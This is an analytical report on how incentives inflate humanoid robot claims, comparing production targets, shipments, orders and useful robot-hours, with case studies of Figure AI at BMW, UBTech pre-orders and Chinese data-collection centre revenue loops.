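# Incentives that inflate humanoid robot production and market claims

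## What humanoid robot claims count, and how incentives can distort them

A humanoid robot has a roughly human body plan, with a torso, two arms, usually a head, and legs. Some counts also include models that roll on a wheeled base. Makers say the shape will let one machine do many jobs, since people built factories, shops and homes around the human body. About 50 companies have raised at least $100 million each to develop humanoids, including about 20 in China and 15 in North America, according to a McKinsey count reported in *Even in Silicon Valley, skepticism looms over robots* (O'Brien, 2025). Two Chinese firms, AgiBot and Unitree, dominate sales. Each shipped over 5,000 humanoids in 2025, while the American firms Figure AI and Tesla each shipped a few hundred or fewer, according to figures from the research firm Omdia published in Fortune (2026).

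The market-research firm IDC reported in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) that more than 18,000 humanoid robots were shipped worldwide in 2025. Counterpoint Research (2026), a competitor of IDC, counted over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. Yu (2026) gave the same total in *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground*, written for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ reported in *Поставки гуманоидных роботов в мире в третьем квартале превысили 16 тысяч* (2026) that Counterpoint counted another 16,000 in the third quarter, bringing the year's total to more than 38,000.

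Few of these robots went to factories. IDC found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours accounted for more than 85% of the 2025 total, while manufacturing and logistics had only early pilots. The mix had shifted somewhat by the first half of 2026, when Counterpoint Research put entertainment, research and data production together at a little over 60%, service and guidance at about 19%, manufacturing at 13%, and warehousing and logistics at 5%. At those shares, about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots went to factories and warehouses worldwide in those six months, some of them for trials.

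Makers, listed companies, banks, parts suppliers and governments publish much larger numbers than these, and most of them benefit when the numbers are high. We need to know what a number counts before we can judge how much that incentive distorts it.

### The sequence of counts

At least seven different quantities turn up in announcements about how many robots there are or will be.

| Count | What it measures | What it leaves open |
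|---|---|---|
| Production target | Robots that a company or government says it will build by a date | Whether anyone will pay for the factory |
| Capacity | Robots that a factory's design allows it to build in a year | How many it actually builds |
| Intended order | Robots named in a letter of intent or framework agreement that does not bind the customer | Whether the customer will ever sign a contract to buy |
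| Binding order | Robots that a customer has contracted to buy | Whether and when the maker delivers |
| Shipment | Robots that have left the maker for a customer | What the customer does with them |
| Deployment | Robots at a customer's site to do a task, pilots included | Whether they do the task well enough to stay |
| Useful robot-hour | Hours of work that a customer needs done and a robot does without a remote operator | Whether a person would do it more cheaply |

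A large number at one step implies little about the next, because different people control each step. Management can set a target alone, but capacity requires someone to fund it, a binding order requires a customer willing to take a risk, and an hour of useful work requires a functioning robot. Makers also deliberately build capacity ahead of sales, since a company that waits for orders before building a plant will deliver late. IDC projected that several leading companies would reach capacity in the tens of thousands a year by 2026. Counterpoint forecasts worldwide shipments of a little over 50,000 that year, so a handful of firms running at full capacity might supply the whole market.

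The drop from intended orders to shipments is even steeper. Chinese makers had announced some 120,000 intended orders by January 2026, according to *80%的具身订单可能是假的，缺订单正让赛道疯狂* (宋, 2026), an investigation for the Chinese business site Huxiu.

Even a maker with many real customers can truthfully report several different figures for the same year. In a statement about its 2025 sales, Unitree (2026) said that it had built more than 6,500 humanoids and delivered more than 5,500 to end customers, and that orders were higher than deliveries. Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) records AgiBot's headline figure of 20,000 in autumn 2026, which is the total the company had ever built up to September. IDC estimates that AgiBot shipped 5,200 in 2025, Counterpoint estimates 9,700 in the first half of 2026, and Counterpoint's market share for the third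 quarter implies roughly 4,600 more. These add up to about 19,500, so AgiBot seems to have shipped most of what it built.

It is harder to see what happens afterwards. According to 宋, even the leading Chinese manufacturers typically open only one or two production lines to humanoid tests, with one or two robots on each line. Companies can describe this in a press release as a deployment at a famous carmaker, which is accurate under the definition above. Customers use the tests to learn how long the robots run, how often they fail and how much human help they need. This account rests largely on unnamed people in the industry, though it fits IDC's description of manufacturing use as early pilots.

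The last step is a product of several terms:

useful robot-hours = robots shipped × share deployed × hours run per robot × share of those hours on work the customer needs × share of that work done without a remote operator

Suppose a maker ships 1,000 robots and customers deploy half of them. Each deployed robot runs for 1,000 hours in a year, half of those hours go on work the customer needs, and the robot does half of that work by itself. The robots then do 125,000 hours of useful work on their own, about what 70 full-time employees work in a year. Raising all three shares from 10% to 90% would raise the useful portion of the robots' potential hours from 0.1% to 73%. The trackers publish only the shipments. IDC and Counterpoint split their totals by use, but neither's release gives hours worked, so readers have to guess the other figures to estimate how much labour humanoids supply.

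An entertainment robot that dances unaided at an event whose organiser has paid for it is doing work that a customer wants done, so its hours count as useful robot-hours. 宋 is stricter and treats the whole 85% that IDC assigns to shows, education and similar uses as short of real commercial use. The case for excluding data-collection centres, where people operate robots to record movements for training AI models, is clearer. A robot there may be busy all day and worth its price to the owner, but it supplies no useful robot-hours because a person is steering it. The same applies to teleoperation (control by a person at a distance) in a shop or factory.

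### Why the trackers disagree

Shipment counts for the first half of 2026 differ widely, although shipments should be easy to count. Research firms' worldwide totals range from about 19,100, by Smart Analytics Global (TechRepublic, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share*, 2026), to nearly 25,000, by IDC (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026). Chinese industry bodies reported much higher figures. One alliance claimed over 30,000 for Chinese vendors alone (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026), and a committee that presented its report at the World Robot Conference in Beijing claimed over 40,000 for China (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026).

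Part of the spread comes from definitions. IDC includes wheeled humanoids in the market and expects them to be among its fastest-growing categories. Unitree leaves its own wheeled two-armed robots out of its total and advises against adding different types together. A commercial market report, *Commercial Humanoid Robotics Market, 2025–2030*, puts two-legged robots alone at 8,000 to 16,000 in 2025, depending on source and definition. Definitions also differ on internal use. Morgan Stanley's forecast for China covers only external sales and excludes prototypes, trials before an order and robots that a maker keeps for itself (Global Times, 2026). A carmaker that used its humanoids mainly in its own plants would therefore add little to that count.

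National shares have the same problem. The apparent fall in IDC's figures, from 95% for Chinese vendors in 2025 to 77.9% for China in the first half of 2026, probably reflects a change in what is being measured. The lower number resembles a share of customers rather than vendors. Smart Analytics Global reports these separately, with Chinese vendors at more than 97% of shipments and Chinese customers at more than 85% of demand.

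Private companies need not publish their sales, so the remaining figures are trackers' estimates, which can be too low as well as too high. Omdia had estimated Unitree's 2025 shipments at around 4,200 before the company disclosed more than 5,500, according to Shen's *Unitree says 2025 humanoid robot shipments topped 5,500, beating forecasts*. The prospectus for Unitree's stock-market listing later listed 5,632 humanoids sold from 2023 to 2025, as reported in China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). A prospectus is better evidence than a press statement because the issuer is legally responsible for it. For the first half of 2026, Counterpoint's estimates are higher than Smart Analytics Global's by about 1,300 robots for AgiBot and at least 1,100 for Unitree. These differences account for most of the gap between the two firms' world totals.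 There is no similar company breakdown to explain the committee's figure of 40,000, which is nearly double Counterpoint's world total. Wheeled models seem unlikely to explain the difference, since Counterpoint's write-up of the market covers makers of wheeled robots.

Estimates differ more on how the robots are used than on how many shipped. Smart Analytics Global assigns more than 70% of first-half shipments to "industrial and commercial applications", which TechRepublic presented as robots "starting to clock in for work". Counterpoint's service, manufacturing and logistics shares add up to only 37%. If both firms are counting roughly the same robots, Smart Analytics Global's "commercial" category must include many that Counterpoint classifies as entertainment or data production. Estimates of the market's value also vary widely. *Commercial Humanoid Robotics Market, 2025–2030* lists published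 estimates for 2025, a year already over, that range from $0.6 billion to $5.6 billion.

### How a number can mislead without a lie

An incentive can act on a claim in three ways, and none of them requires anybody to state a falsehood.

The most familiar distortion is overstatement. For example, a management team that privately expects to build between 2,000 and 10,000 robots might announce a target of 10,000. The team believes it could build that many, and because a target is an aim, missing it would not make the announcement false. If a high target brings in money and missing it does the company little harm, management has an incentive to publish the top of its range.

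Because there are so many counts and trackers, a company can also choose which accurate number to publish. In a press release on 22 January 2026, Unitree (2026) claimed first place in the world for humanoid shipments in 2025, with more than 5,500 by its own count. The next day AgiBot's announcement, carried in RoboticsTomorrow's *AGIBOT Tops IDC Robot Ranking in Five Major Application Scenarios* (2026), cited IDC and claimed first place with 5,200. Wheeled robots don't explain the conflict, because adding Unitree's to its count would only raise its total further above AgiBot's. IDC must have had a lower estimate for Unitree, as Omdia did. AgiBot could also cite narrower rankings, such as first place in full-size humanoids with 1,300 units.

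A subtler version uses a true number from one step of the sequence to support a claim about a later step. According to Tao and Zhang, the committee behind the 40,000 figure cited first-half shipments as evidence that applications had reached full rollout. Even an accurate shipment count cannot show that applications have reached that stage.

Selection can inflate market forecasts even when every forecaster is honest. Suppose ten firms forecast the same market, each without bias, and a typical forecast is off by a factor of two in either direction (one standard deviation on a logarithmic scale). The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest forecast tends to be 2^1.54, or about 2.9, times the true value. With fifty firms, roughly the number that McKinsey counted, the multiple is about 4.8. An investor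 who backs the boldest plan, or an editor who prints the biggest figure, therefore tends to choose an overestimate. Real forecasts are not independent, since everyone reads the same reports, which shrinks the multiple but also means that the whole group can be wrong in the same direction.

Researchers who study large construction projects, most notably the Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg, have long distinguished two explanations for forecasts that err in the forecaster's favour. One is optimism bias, in which people sincerely underestimate how long a project will take or what it will cost. The other is strategic misrepresentation, in which people deliberately claim more than they expect in order to win money or approval. Sincere optimists may improve when shown how earlier forecasts turned out, but people who overstate on purpose already know their claims are inflated and will stop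 only when overstating does them more harm than good.

Outsiders have trouble telling sincere optimism from deliberate exaggeration, because both produce high claims, stated confidently. Better evidence comes from comparing what a company tells investors with what it orders from suppliers, or from internal forecasts that surface in litigation. If investors fund only founders who forecast enormous sales, the industry's claims will be as inflated as if the founders were lying, even though they may believe their forecasts. To someone correcting a claim, the motive often matters less than the size and direction of the usual error.

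### Which count is inflated

Forecasts have sometimes been too low. *Global humanoid robot shipments to exceed 10,000 units by 2027* (Omdia, July 2024) forecast 38,000 shipments a year by 2030. Omdia's own count passed 13,000 in 2025, two years ahead of the date in the title, and Counterpoint's count for the first nine months of 2026 exceeded the 2030 forecast. Other firms have raised their forecasts too. IDC's for 2030 went from 510,000 in April 2026 to more than 750,000 in September, and Morgan Stanley has repeatedly raised its forecast for China. Applying a blanket discount to unit forecasts in 2024 would have made Omdia's forecast even less accurate.

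In 2024 Omdia expected car manufacturing to be the first use of humanoid robots, but more went to stages and laboratories. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025* forecast that logistics, manufacturing and automotive would make up 72% of installations in 2027. In the first half of 2026, manufacturing and logistics made up 18%. That share is rising, but it would have to quadruple to meet the 2027 forecast. Growth in the third quarter of 2026 came mainly from shops, theme parks and public venues, according to DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026). A Counterpoint release in August 2026 forecast that service and industrial uses together would overtake entertainment, research and data production within five years.

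Whether a claim is inflated depends on what it counts. Shipment forecasts from 2024 were too low, but forecasts of factory work look too high so far, and there are hardly any public figures for testing claims about useful robot-hours. Li (2026), in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, says it is still an open question whether the robots can work reliably and cheaply enough to justify building them at scale. Another record quarter of shipments would not settle that question.

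## Startup fundraising

Humanoid robot startups spend heavily for years before they earn much, so most depend on venture capital funds. These funds buy shares in young private companies and hope to sell them for far more when the company goes public or a larger one buys it. The way funds choose companies pushes published forecasts upwards.

### How funding rounds select hopeful plans

Startups raise money in stages. A seed round might pay for a prototype, and later rounds (Series A, B, C and so on) pay for a product, a factory and a sales force. The money from each round usually lasts a year or two. Staging protects investors, who can stop funding a company if its progress disappoints them. It also means a company with no sales must keep coming up with something to persuade investors to fund the next stage, such as a famous customer or an impressive video.

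Most of the companies a venture fund backs return little or nothing, so one or two successes have to make up for the rest. Suppose a fund has $500 million, wants to triple it, and buys a tenth of each of 20 companies for $25 million apiece. If each company has a modest plan with a 50% chance of making it worth $1 billion, the fund can expect ten successes. Its share of each would be worth $100 million, for a total of $1 billion, a third less than its goal. If each plan instead has a 5% chance of making the company worth $50 billion, the fund has a 64% chance of at least one success, and a single success would bring it $5 billion. Many funds would choose the second portfolio despite its 36% chance of losing everything.

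A founder who expects to sell 2,000 robots a year to car plants may be right and still fail to raise money. That founder hires few people, and journalists have little reason to ask for a forecast. The public therefore hears mostly from founders who expected enormous sales, all of whom may be sincere. Later rounds repeat this selection, because founders who have grown more cautious since the last round will find it harder to raise the next one.

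Optimistic investors also set the price of a funding round. A company that wants $1 billion needs enough believers to fill the round, even if the average investor is unconvinced. One of those believers, the lead investor, usually negotiates the price per share, and multiplying that price by all the company's shares gives the valuation reported in the news. An investor who thinks the company is worth a quarter as much stays out. Sceptics can push down the price of a publicly traded stock by borrowing shares and selling them, but they can rarely do this with a private company.

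In *The Humanoid Robot Delusion* (Dotan, 2026), Ajay Agrawal, a partner at the investment firm Bain Capital, argues that a mechanical human is too complicated for most jobs. Agrawal believes in robotics generally and has backed a company that makes drones for counting warehouse stock. Investors will also fund other robots with narrower jobs: Zipline, which delivers goods by drone, raised money at a $7.6 billion valuation. Before the AI boom, many investors avoided robotics altogether. Modar Alaoui, a venture capitalist who founded the Humanoids Summit, an industry conference, told O'Brien that Silicon Valley had long thought robots too complicated, too capital-intensive and boring.

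Despite this caution, some investors still paid high prices. Skild AI, a Pittsburgh company that writes software for robots, raised $1.4 billion in January 2026 at a valuation of $14 billion, according to Dotan. It had disclosed $30 million in revenue, so the valuation was more than 460 times its sales. Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* reports that robotics startups of all kinds raised more than $18.8 billion in the first half of 2026, compared with a record $15 billion in all of 2025. The essay argues that much of the industry's optimism is deliberate, because it justifies high valuations. This motive is plausible, but the essay infers it mainly from who benefits from the optimism.

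### What a $39 billion valuation requires

Figure AI, a California company that Brett Adcock founded in 2022, has one of the highest valuations of any humanoid startup. It raised $675 million in early 2024 at a valuation of $2.6 billion, according to TIME. In September 2025 it announced a Series C round of more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). That was 15 times its valuation about a year and a half earlier.

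A rough calculation shows how large a success would justify that price. Suppose investors want an expected return of 15% a year for eight years. Their money must then multiply by 1.15^8, or about 3.06, so the company must be worth about $119 billion on average at the end. If it has a one in ten chance of success and is worth nothing if it fails, it must be worth ten times that average, or about $1.2 trillion, if it succeeds. The result depends heavily on these inputs, which are illustrative because nobody outside the round knows what its investors assumed.

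| Chance of success | Value needed for a 15% return | Value needed for a 25% return |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $239 billion | $465 billion |
| 1 in 4 | $477 billion | $930 billion |
| 1 in 10 | $1.2 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

The table ignores dilution, the shrinking of existing shareholders' stakes when a company issues new shares. If later rounds left today's shareholders with 70% of Figure, the $1.2 trillion would become $1.7 trillion. A correction in the other direction is also needed, because venture investors commonly negotiate the right to get their money back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. This makes their shares worth more than an employee's, so applying their price to every share overstates what they think the company is worth.

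If the stock market valued Figure at 25 times its annual profit, the company would need to earn $48 billion a year to be worth $1.2 trillion. At an annual profit of $5,000 per robot, that would take more than nine million working robots. With the same assumptions, a forecast of 50,000 robots would support a valuation of about $6 billion, less than a sixth of the $39 billion valuation at which investors bought in. A founder who has raised money at that valuation can hardly publish the smaller forecast.

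Brett Adcock was making large forecasts before Figure had a large valuation. "We can sell millions of humanoids, billions maybe," he told Fortune (2023), when the company had raised tens of millions of dollars and had no prototype ready for the market. More recently, he described a plan to go from thousands of robots this year to a million a year in a podcast interview, Sourcery's *Brett Adcock, CEO of Figure*. Investors probably picked a founder who already made large forecasts, since the 2023 statement suggests that the valuation did not cause them.

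### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure aimed early on to have humanoids doing useful commercial work by 2024, according to New Atlas. In January 2024 it announced an agreement with BMW to bring robots to the carmaker's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The press release called the agreement commercial but described a staged approach with milestones, and neither company disclosed the price or duration. Figure's $675 million funding round followed within weeks.

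Figure's second model, Figure 02, had a trial run at the plant in 2024. BMW Group then said that the two companies would keep preparing it for future use in production. In November, Figure released a video that BimmerLife (2024) described as showing the robot making up to 1,000 placements a day. According to TIME, Adcock had also claimed that Figure 02 could perform 80% to 90% of manual human tasks. At BMW it performed a single task, picking up sheet-metal parts and placing them on a fixture for other robots to weld.

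In February 2025, Adcock wrote on LinkedIn that Figure had "a fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for BMW. But a BMW spokesperson interviewed for *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI* (Del Rey, 2025) said that only one Figure robot worked at the plant at any given time, and that it was practising outside production hours. BMW would not say whether it had one robot or several taking turns. The robot moved into live production in March, still working alone on the same task. On 31 March, Adcock posted a video of this work, in which a second robot stood idle beside the first.

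In the month of the "fleet" post, Figure was trying to raise $1.5 billion at a valuation of nearly $40 billion, according to a Reuters report that Del Rey cites. The timing is consistent with a fundraising motive but does not prove one, because Adcock promotes the company all year.

Neither Adcock nor the company answered Del Rey's questions. *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* (Temkin, 2025) reported in June that Figure had objected to press coverage of the BMW work and that Adcock had publicly threatened to sue one publication. When an interviewer at the Bloomberg Tech conference asked whether the BMW relationship was a pilot or had commercial value, Adcock talked about the technical benefits of having robots on a factory floor but gave no specifics.

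Figure published much better evidence in November 2025, when it retired the model. Its *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reported more than 1,250 hours of running time and more than 90,000 parts loaded during an 11-month deployment. BMW Group later published the same totals, though it counted ten months, and called the project a successful pilot. Assembly Magazine (2025) reported that two robots took part. The plant therefore had more than one robot, as Adcock had implied, but "fleet" overstated the number, and the description of the robots' work was even less accurate.

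A robot working ten hours a day, five days a week, would reach the published total of 1,250 hours in 25 weeks. That matches Figure's mention of six months of daily running and BMW's account that one robot worked at a time, so the 11 months probably include a long period of installation and testing. Loading the published total of 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours averages 720 per ten-hour shift, compared with the "up to 1,000" a day in the 2024 video.

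The 30,000 cars are less impressive than they sound. The robot loaded three parts in each cycle, so 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, one for every car. Over 1,250 hours, that averages one cycle every 150 seconds. BMW's task required an 84-second cycle, with up to 37 seconds for loading. The robot may have been slower than required, or it may have spent much of its time waiting for the line, but the totals don't show which. Figure also set targets of more than 99% correct placement per shift and no human interventions, but its account gave no results for either. At 240 cycles a shift, a robot that only just met the accuracy target would still get two or three cycles wrong every day.

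Even so, this is some of the most informative evidence that any humanoid maker has released. The customer confirmed the hours, and the robot did work that a car plant needed. If every hour was useful and nobody steered the robot remotely, the pilot supplied about 70% of the hours that one full-time employee works in a year.

In June 2026 BMW Group (2026) announced that it was bringing Figure back to Spartanburg, where the newer Figure 03 would start on the harder job of taking unsorted parts out of containers and arranging them on a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. The announcement gave no number of robots or hours. Figure AI's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* described the work as a first demonstration. BMW told Automotive Logistics (*Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg*) that it was validating the application and was not announcing target quantities. A repeat customer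 is a good sign, but BMW was still testing two and a half years after the original agreement. It also chose a wheeled robot from another supplier, Hexagon, for its first humanoid pilot in Europe, at Leipzig.

### Production claims and working hours

Figure's manufacturing claims have grown much faster than its published record of work. In March 2025, it introduced a factory called BotQ, whose first line would have the capacity to build up to 12,000 robots a year, according to The Robot Report's *Figure AI unveils BotQ high-volume humanoid manufacturing facility* (2025). Figure AI's *Introducing Figure 03* added a production target of 100,000 robots in total over the following four years.

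The claim grew when others repeated it. Automotive Logistics wrote that Figure was confident of increasing production "from the current 12,000 to 100,000" within four years. The 12,000 was the number of robots the line could build in a year, and the 100,000 was a four-year total. A reader would take the sentence to mean that Figure already built 12,000 robots a year and would soon build 100,000 a year.

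Figure later announced that it had delivered more than 350 of its third-generation robots, and that production had risen from one a day to one an hour in under 120 days. The company called this a 24-fold improvement, according to eWeek's *Figure’s Humanoid Robot Factory Just Hit a Major Production Milestone*. Daily output rises 24-fold only if the factory runs day and night, since a single eight-hour shift at that rate produces eight robots a day.

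In *Ramping Figure 03 Production*, Figure AI claims only to have "demonstrated" a cycle time of one robot per hour. A factory can reach that rate for an afternoon without sustaining it for a year. Even if Figure's BotQ factory ran at that rate without stopping, it would build 8,760 robots a year, fewer than the 12,000 Figure had given as the line's initial capacity.

Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that by November 2026 Adcock was saying BotQ could build about 40,000 robots a year at full rate and that Figure had "well over a thousand" on its campus. That is more than the 700 to 800 staff there. Figure has a good reason to keep the robots, because they learn from recorded experience and a larger fleet records more of it. But robots that stay at Figure don't count as shipments, and their training hours don't count as useful robot-hours.

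Figure 02 worked 1,250 hours at BMW. At one robot an hour, BotQ would take 52 days of continuous running to build one robot for each of those hours. At 40,000 robots a year, it would take 11 days. This comparison shows the gap between production and work, but it is a little unfair because the hours are from an older model and Figure has other customers, including the retail group Catalyst Brands. Figure could correct it by publishing hours for Figure 03.

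### Demonstration videos

A startup whose robots have logged few working hours can still release a video of them. Former employees told The Wall Street Journal (2025) that while Figure was discussing a partnership with Amazon, its employees built a demonstration in which the robot lifted heavy objects. Some months later, Adcock told staff that the two companies had decided not to go ahead. Building a demonstration for a possible customer is normal, but a successful one is weak evidence that the customer will buy.

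James Vincent, a journalist who toured humanoid makers for Harper's Magazine, said in Science Friday's *What's The Reality Behind The Humanoid Robot Hype?* (2025) that companies edit their videos selectively to attract investment. Some robots in the clips are controlled by a remote operator wearing a virtual-reality headset. Others move by themselves but cannot adapt to their surroundings, so a robot that does a perfect backflip may be unable to cope with a moved chair. Companies also choose which tasks to show. Jonathan Hurst, a co-founder of the robot maker Agility Robotics, told Ars Technica's *The skeptic's guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026) that viewers who see a humanoid dance assume more about its other abilities than they would with a robot arm.

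A company can hide frequent failures by publishing only a robot's best attempt. In September 2026, Figure reported that its Helix 2.5 software had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, in 30 homes where it had not trained. If attempts are independent, a company filming a robot with that success rate has a 92% chance of recording at least one success in three attempts and a 98% chance in five. A household that wanted ten such chores done in a row would see all ten succeed about 0.3% of the time.

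Longer footage is harder to fake and gives the viewer more information. OODA Loop reported that in 2025 Figure released an update in which its robot handled packages on a conveyor belt for an hour of "uninterrupted logistics work". But a robot that fails on average once every 20 minutes still has about a 5% chance of running for an hour without failing, and a company that records enough hours will eventually capture a failure-free one. An unbroken hour is strong evidence of reliability only if the company announces beforehand which hour it will show.

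Some companies now also publish their failures. Figure's 56% implies the robot failed or stalled in nearly half its attempts, and in its BMW write-up the company named the forearm as the part that broke most often. According to Prof G Media, the Chinese humanoid maker UBTech has admitted that its robots are at best half as productive as the people they are supposed to replace. These admissions deserve more weight than most of the industry's claims because they run against the companies' interests. But they are still the companies' own figures, and nobody independent has tested Figure's home demonstrations.

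Humanoid companies still usually make their case with short clips. On 18 November 2026 Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid called Optimus, told a summit that most humanoid demonstrations were staged. He gave the example of a robot that could no longer find an apple once someone moved the table it was on. Five days later Adcock posted a 41-second clip of a Figure 03 finding the apple after a person moved the table. The clip addressed Musk's example, but it could not rebut his broader claim because viewers had no way of knowing how many attempts Figure had made.

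### The defence of ambitious claims

Venture investors know that most of their companies will fail and that sellers exaggerate. The one-in-ten chance in the example above already accounts for the failures. Agility Robotics says that its robots cost $10 to $12 an hour to run and may eventually cost $2 or $3. In *AI Is Getting a Body* (Beer, 2026), Michael Beer of the venture firm Alumni Ventures discounts these figures because Agility is preparing to list on the stock market. If all buyers of shares do the same, inflated plans may not mislead them.

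Discounting forecasts can also encourage founders to inflate them. If investors routinely halve every forecast, a founder who expects to build 10,000 robots has to claim 20,000 to be understood correctly. The exaggeration becomes a convention that insiders understand, but the newspapers, governments and forecasters that repeat the 20,000 often don't know that they should halve it.

The defence also assumes that investors receive accurate information. Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, disputes this in a lawsuit he filed in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025. He alleges that Figure fired him days after he warned executives about the safety of its robots, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He says he warned them that the robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that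 Figure showed investors a product safety plan and scrapped it immediately after the round closed, which could amount to fraud, according to Asia Business Daily's *Former Safety Chief Claims He Was Fired After Raising Safety Concerns*. Figure says that it dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and will discredit the allegations in court. No trial had tested them by early December 2026.

Setting a high production target can make it easier to reach. Figure says that no mature supply chain for humanoids exists, so it builds most of the robot itself and looks for outside suppliers who can grow with it. A supplier expecting orders for 500 robots will make motors in small batches at a high price, but one expecting orders for 100,000 may invest in a production line, which lowers the cost and makes the larger number more achievable. High targets also attract engineers, and Figure has recruited from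 Boston Dynamics, Tesla, Google DeepMind and Apple. It went from no robots to more than a thousand in about four years. A company with a cautious plan might never have raised the money to do that.

This argument only defends claims about the future. A target of 12,000 robots can lead a supplier to build the production line needed to meet it, but saying in February 2025 that a fleet was already at work could not add a second robot to BMW's line. In a podcast interview published in November 2026, Adcock hoped that a Figure robot would manage several hours of chores in any home within six months, but stressed that this was not a promise. Anyone can check this latest forecast in May 2027, provided that someone outside Figure chooses the home.

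## How orders and revenue can be made to look larger

A startup can raise its early rounds on forecasts and videos, but later investors and stock exchanges ask for customers and sales. Customers and sales are harder to inflate than a production target because someone outside the company has to sign something or pay. Many Chinese makers need such outside partners quickly. 梁 and 孙 (2026) reported in *具身智能产业链企业密集奔赴港股“赶考* that in late August 2026, more than 50 companies in robotics and its supply chain were waiting to list in Hong Kong.

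### What an order commits the buyer to

Makers use the word "order" for agreements that range from an expression of interest to a contract to pay.

| Form | What the buyer has agreed to | Usual cost of backing out |
|---|---|---|
| Letter of intent | Interest in buying, often with a number and a rough date | Nothing |
| Multi-year framework | Terms for future purchases, often with a maximum quantity | Nothing, until the buyer places a firm order under it |
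| Refundable pre-order | A place in the queue | Nothing, if the whole deposit is refundable |
| Pilot | A test of a few robots, sometimes for a fee | The fee |
| Binding purchase | Payment for a stated number of robots | The deposit, or damages under the contract |

Chinese makers have described letters of intent, framework agreements and pilots as orders, according to 宋. If a factory signs a framework agreement for up to 1,000 robots over three years, the maker can announce a deal of that size, even though the factory would not breach the agreement by buying only ten.

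The extreme case is the 120,000 intended orders that Chinese makers had announced by January 2026. 宋 does not break them down by company or say how long customers had to buy. China had a little over 290 publicly disclosed humanoid tenders in 2025, worth 1.81 billion yuan in total, and only four exceeded 100 million yuan. According to its stock-market prospectus, 宇树科技's *招股说明书* (2026), Unitree earned 868 million yuan from humanoids that year, or about 160,000 yuan per robot. At that price, 120,000 robots would cost 19 billion yuan, more than ten times the value of the tenders.

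Private companies do not have to publish their purchases, so the tenders leave out some real demand. Shipments are a fairer check. Even if every humanoid shipped worldwide in the first nine months of 2026 had filled one of these intended orders, more than two thirds of the orders would still have been unfilled.

UBTech, a Shenzhen maker whose shares trade in Hong Kong, has published figures for pre-orders, sales and capacity that differ widely. It sold 1,079 full-size humanoids in 2025 for 820 million yuan ($118 million), according to *UBTECH leads world in full-size* (2026), an article on a Shenzhen government website. The article's growth rate of 35,866% implies that UBTech sold three in 2024. By July 2026 it had announced more than 13,300 pre-orders for the U1, a companion robot for consumers, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Humanoid Robot Boom Moves to Mass Production* (2026). That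 is 12 times its full-size sales in 2025.

The U1 costs from about 120,000 to 990,000 yuan. If every buyer chose the cheapest version, the pre-orders would bring in 1.6 billion yuan. They would bring in 10 billion at the 760,000 yuan that UBTech earned per full-size robot in 2025. ChinaTechNews mentions no deposit or cancellation terms, and nobody can treat either sum as future revenue without knowing them.

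UBTech has also built capacity well ahead of its past sales. In March 2026 it signed a framework agreement with a software division of Siemens and said it aimed for a capacity of 10,000 humanoids that year, according to Shenzhen Daily's *UBTECH, Siemens forge strategic partnership to scale robot production* (2026). Its founder, Zhou Jian, cited a surge in orders. In September it opened a plant in Liuzhou with slightly more capacity than that, designed to finish a robot every ten minutes. At that pace the plant could build all the full-size humanoids UBTech sold in 2025 in 23 eight-hour shifts. Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH lance une usine de 10 000 robots humanoïdes* (2026) noted that the company had not said how many firm orders it had. The plant will mainly make industrial models, so the consumer pre-orders do little to explain the need for it.

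### The data-collection centre loop

An intended order becomes revenue only when a customer pays. Robot makers have earned revenue quickly from data-collection centres because local governments supply much of the money.

Operators there record training data by steering robots through jobs such as folding clothes or tightening screws, over and over. 叶 (2026), in *机器人商业订单被指虚假繁荣 业内人士怎么看？*, and 黄 (2026), in *数采商眼里的具身智能*, describe much the same arrangement:

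1. A robot maker and a local state-backed investor set up a joint venture to run a centre. The local side may supply 80% to 90% of the initial investment, according to a source in The Straits Times' *China slows humanoid robot IPO rush as hype outruns reality* (2026).
2. The joint venture buys robots from the maker.
3. The maker books the sale as revenue and adds the robots to its shipments.
4. The centre hires operators and records data.
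5. The maker buys data back over the following years to train its own models.

Suppose the joint venture starts with 30 million yuan, of which the maker supplies 15%, or 4.5 million. The venture buys 100 robots at 200,000 yuan each, and the maker promises to buy 5 million yuan of data a year for three years. The maker receives 20 million yuan and eventually pays out 19.5 million. It gains almost no cash, though it gets the data and a stake in the venture. But in the first year it reports 20 million yuan of new revenue. If investors value the company at ten times its sales, that adds 200 million yuan to its valuation.

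Ordinary accounts show only part of this. If the maker controlled the joint venture, accounting rules would require it to cancel out the sale, because it would be selling to itself. With a 15% stake, it can usually book the revenue. Its 4.5 million yuan appears in the cash-flow statement as an investment, separately from the 20 million it receives for the robots, so its cash flow from operations also looks healthy in the first year. In the second year, the centre already has its robots, so a maker that wants to report 50% growth must sell 30 million yuan of robots to new centres.

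The maker may also delay buying the data or push for a lower price. 黄 interviewed a data supplier who had seen centres spend 500 to 1,000 yuan producing an hour of data, offer it for a few hundred and still find no buyer. The local investor then bears most of the loss, while the maker has already booked its revenue.

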